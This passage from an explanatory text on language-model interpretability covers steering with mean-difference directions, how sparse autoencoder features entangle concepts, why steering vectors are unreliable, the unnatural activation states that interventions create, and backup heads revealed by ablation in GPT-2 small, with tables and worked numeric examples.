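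Sadeghi and Becker divided the questions that each model always got wrong by how often the model repeated its main answer in five further samples. An error counted as uncertain if the answer reappeared at most twice, and as confident if it reappeared at least four times. The table gives the increase in abstentions under steering, in percentage points.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
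| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The random direction had the same side effect on unrelated text. It also changed uncertain errors more than confident ones, and a stronger random push widened that gap. Uncertain answers seem to change under almost any disturbance, so the contrast between the first and third rows is weak evidence that the direction represents "unknown", much weaker than the contrast between the first two rows.

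Steering rarely produced the right answer. Among wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly in at least one other sample, steering corrected 11, 3 and 3 per cent in the three models, compared with 6, 6 and 9 per cent for the random direction. These groups contained only 33 to 71 questions.

For this concept, the best probe steered Qwen and Gemma nearly as well as the mean difference did. In Llama, the probe raised abstentions on uncertain errors by 32 points, compared with 44 for the mean difference.

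Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models through a linear map fitted on unrelated text. Qwen's "unknown" direction, when mapped into Gemma, pointed partly away from Gemma's own (cosine −0.36), but it still raised abstentions on Gemma's uncertain errors by 7 points. Someone who had compared only the two averages would have predicted a decrease.

### Effects on other concepts

A direction that steers the intended concept may also change others. In the earlier example of French texts, which are often about France, the mean difference for French contained 0.8 of the direction for France. Adding that mean difference would push the model towards both the French language and the topic of France, and the steering would still pass a test that measured only the language.

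Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured several concepts at once. They generated 382,459 sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could set the correlation between two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating some sentences more often. They then compared probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder for finding these concepts in the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to represent each list of activations with a few active features out of many.

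They scored each method by how closely its best feature for a concept followed that concept's labels:

| Correlation between the two concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Probes and one type of autoencoder, SpADE, kept their accuracy |
| Above 0.5 | Both began to deteriorate |
| Up to 0.9 | Probes were still the most accurate method |
| Up to 1.0 | An autoencoder trained on differences between pairs of sentences stayed stable, at a lower accuracy than probes had at low correlations |

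When two concepts have a correlation of 1, the labels alone can't separate them, so any method that does must rely on further assumptions. The last autoencoder assumes that only a few concepts change between the two sentences of a pair.

Mueller and colleagues found that increasing an autoencoder feature increased the intended concept but also changed many others, even though most features followed only one concept. They set each concept's best feature to five times its highest normal value and used probes to read all the concepts from the model's final layer. The average ratio of the change in the intended concept to the total change in the others was between 0.25 and 0.84 for the autoencoders they reported, so the unintended changes typically added up to more than the intended one. This happened even when the correlation in the training sentences was only 0.1, so a better-balanced dataset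 wouldn't have prevented it.

Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't show that the features are independent, because each could still affect more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises concept A by 2 and concept B by 1, and another raises A by 1 and B by 2, changing both raises A and B by 3 each, which is exactly the sum of the separate effects.

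Mueller and colleagues measured the other concepts with probes rather than in the model's text, so some of the changes might not have affected what it wrote. They also steered with autoencoder features instead of mean differences. But their main result applies to both kinds of direction. A direction that varies with only one concept in recorded activations can still change several concepts when added to the model's activations.

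### Why steering is unreliable

A direction that works on average can still fail on individual prompts or have the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025) studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each question, he took the activations for the answer that showed the behaviour and subtracted those for the answer that didn't. He then averaged the differences to get the steering direction.

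Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, if the differences for two questions are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their mean is (1, 0), and both have a cosine of 0.98 with it. If they are (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), the mean is (0, 0.2), and the cosine is only 0.20. The second mean is a correct average, but it leaves out most of each difference. Comparing the individual differences with their mean is therefore a simple check to make before steering.

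Behaviours were also easier to steer when the two groups of activations were further apart along the mean difference, relative to their spread. This doesn't conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's results, because they compared different directions for the same concept, while Braun compared different behaviours along the same kind of direction.

Braun also computed directions from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, these directions differed clearly but steered the model about equally well, so successful steering can't show which direction the model normally uses. He suggests that steering is unreliable because a single straight direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. His evidence for this is indirect, since his main findings are correlations across datasets.

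### Combinations that never occur naturally

An intervention that changes one input while its correlates stay fixed can put a system in a state it never normally reaches. An example is the earlier unit with two rules, whose two inputs have a correlation of 0.99. It fires when the first input exceeds 1, but if the inputs differ by more than 0.5, it fires when the second exceeds 1 instead.

Start with both inputs at 0.8, where the unit is silent:

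| Intervention | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the first by 0.3 | (1.1, 0.8) | fires |
| Raise the first by 1 | (1.8, 0.8) | silent |
| Raise both by 1 | (1.8, 1.8) | fires |

The larger change to the first input makes that input seem not to matter, although it decides nearly every natural spike. The result is true of the unit, but in a state that natural inputs almost never produce. Raising the input by 0.3 gives a more useful answer because a gap of 0.3 is unusual but not extreme for inputs that naturally differ by about 0.14. Raising both inputs together avoids the problem but can't distinguish their effects. If the correlation between them were exactly 1, any intervention that separated them would create an unnatural state.

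Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such states after several common interventions on language models, including adding a mean difference and activation patching. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, and it can produce an unnatural state even when every copied value is natural. If two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen with nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes, where the range of one activation doesn't depend on the others.

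They also constructed a small network in which a mean difference gives the right output for the wrong reason. The network has four inputs and three units, each of which sets negative results to zero:

- unit 1: $0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5$
- unit 2: $x_2 - 0.5$
- unit 3: $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$

The answer is A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. There are two natural inputs for each answer, and the mean difference between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

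| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering succeeds on both B inputs, but on the first it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the direction acts through the network's normal route to A. Recording which units become active would reveal the mistake.

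Such a side route can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third answer and a context signal to the network. At some levels of this signal, the steered network gave answer A, as intended, but at others it gave the third answer, which no natural input produces at those levels.

Unnatural activations can't affect the output if later layers don't respond to the change. Whether they are a problem also depends on the claim. They can still show that adding a direction changes a model's answers, but the altered activations have to resemble natural ones to show that the model normally produces its answers this way.

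One can measure the resemblance with the covariance matrix. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, calculates

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top} C^{-1}(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the altered list of activations and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the natural mean. For two activations with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the combination (1, 1) has a distance of 1.03, but (1, −1) has a distance of 4.47. Each value on its own is only one standard deviation from the mean, so checking the activations one at a time would miss the problem.

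The library flags distances above 2 by default. That limit is reasonable for two activations but too strict for longer lists, because the distance grows with the number of activations. With ten Gaussian activations, about 95 per cent of natural cases would exceed 2. The researcher could set a better limit by measuring the distances of natural activations set aside for comparison.

Grant and colleagues instead tried to prevent unnatural states by adding a penalty when training the procedure that decides which part of the activations to swap. The penalty was larger when the altered activations were farther from natural ones with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the altered activations more natural without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, the penalty also helped the procedure work on cases outside its training data.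 They caution that hidden routes may remain even when the distance is smaller. The penalty also uses an average of natural activations as its target, and an average can be unnatural. In the small network, for example, the mean of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which produces the answer B.

### Removing a component that has a backup

Researchers often test a component by ablation, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average value. The output may barely change even if the component normally contributes to it, because another component can take over.

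In the standard example, GPT-2 small, a small language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three of its 144 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens) do most of the copying of "Mary" to the end. Removing these three increases the effect of other heads, which act as backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation could find eight known backup heads. It first removed each head on its own and ranked the heads by the effect. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When it instead ranked heads by how much the effect of removing each one grew once the three main heads were gone, the figure rose to 94 per cent.

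*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes this kind of compensation partly to a step that rescales the activations, which enlarges what remains when a component is removed. The paper itself argues that much of the apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model.

Suppose a main head adds 10 to the score for "Mary", and a second head always subtracts 40 per cent of what the main head adds, so the score is 6. If the main head is removed, the second head subtracts nothing and the score is 0. Someone who assumed that the second head would still subtract 4 would expect a score of −4. The difference of 4 looks like a repair, although no component is doing anything new.

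In this example, the main head directly adds 10 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 6. Both numbers are correct because they measure different things.

The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compares replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with its average over a dataset. The two change the component by different amounts, and some replacements take it outside its natural range, so two researchers could remove the same head and report different effects. In the example, if the main head's average contribution over a dataset were 5, replacing its output with that average would lower the score from 6 to 3 instead of to 0.

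Removing components in combination can expose backups, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three to test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids testing them all by starting from main heads identified in earlier research, so it can't find the backups of undiscovered main heads. Each further removal may also move the remaining activations further from their natural values, which makes it harder to tell a real backup from a route created by the ablation.
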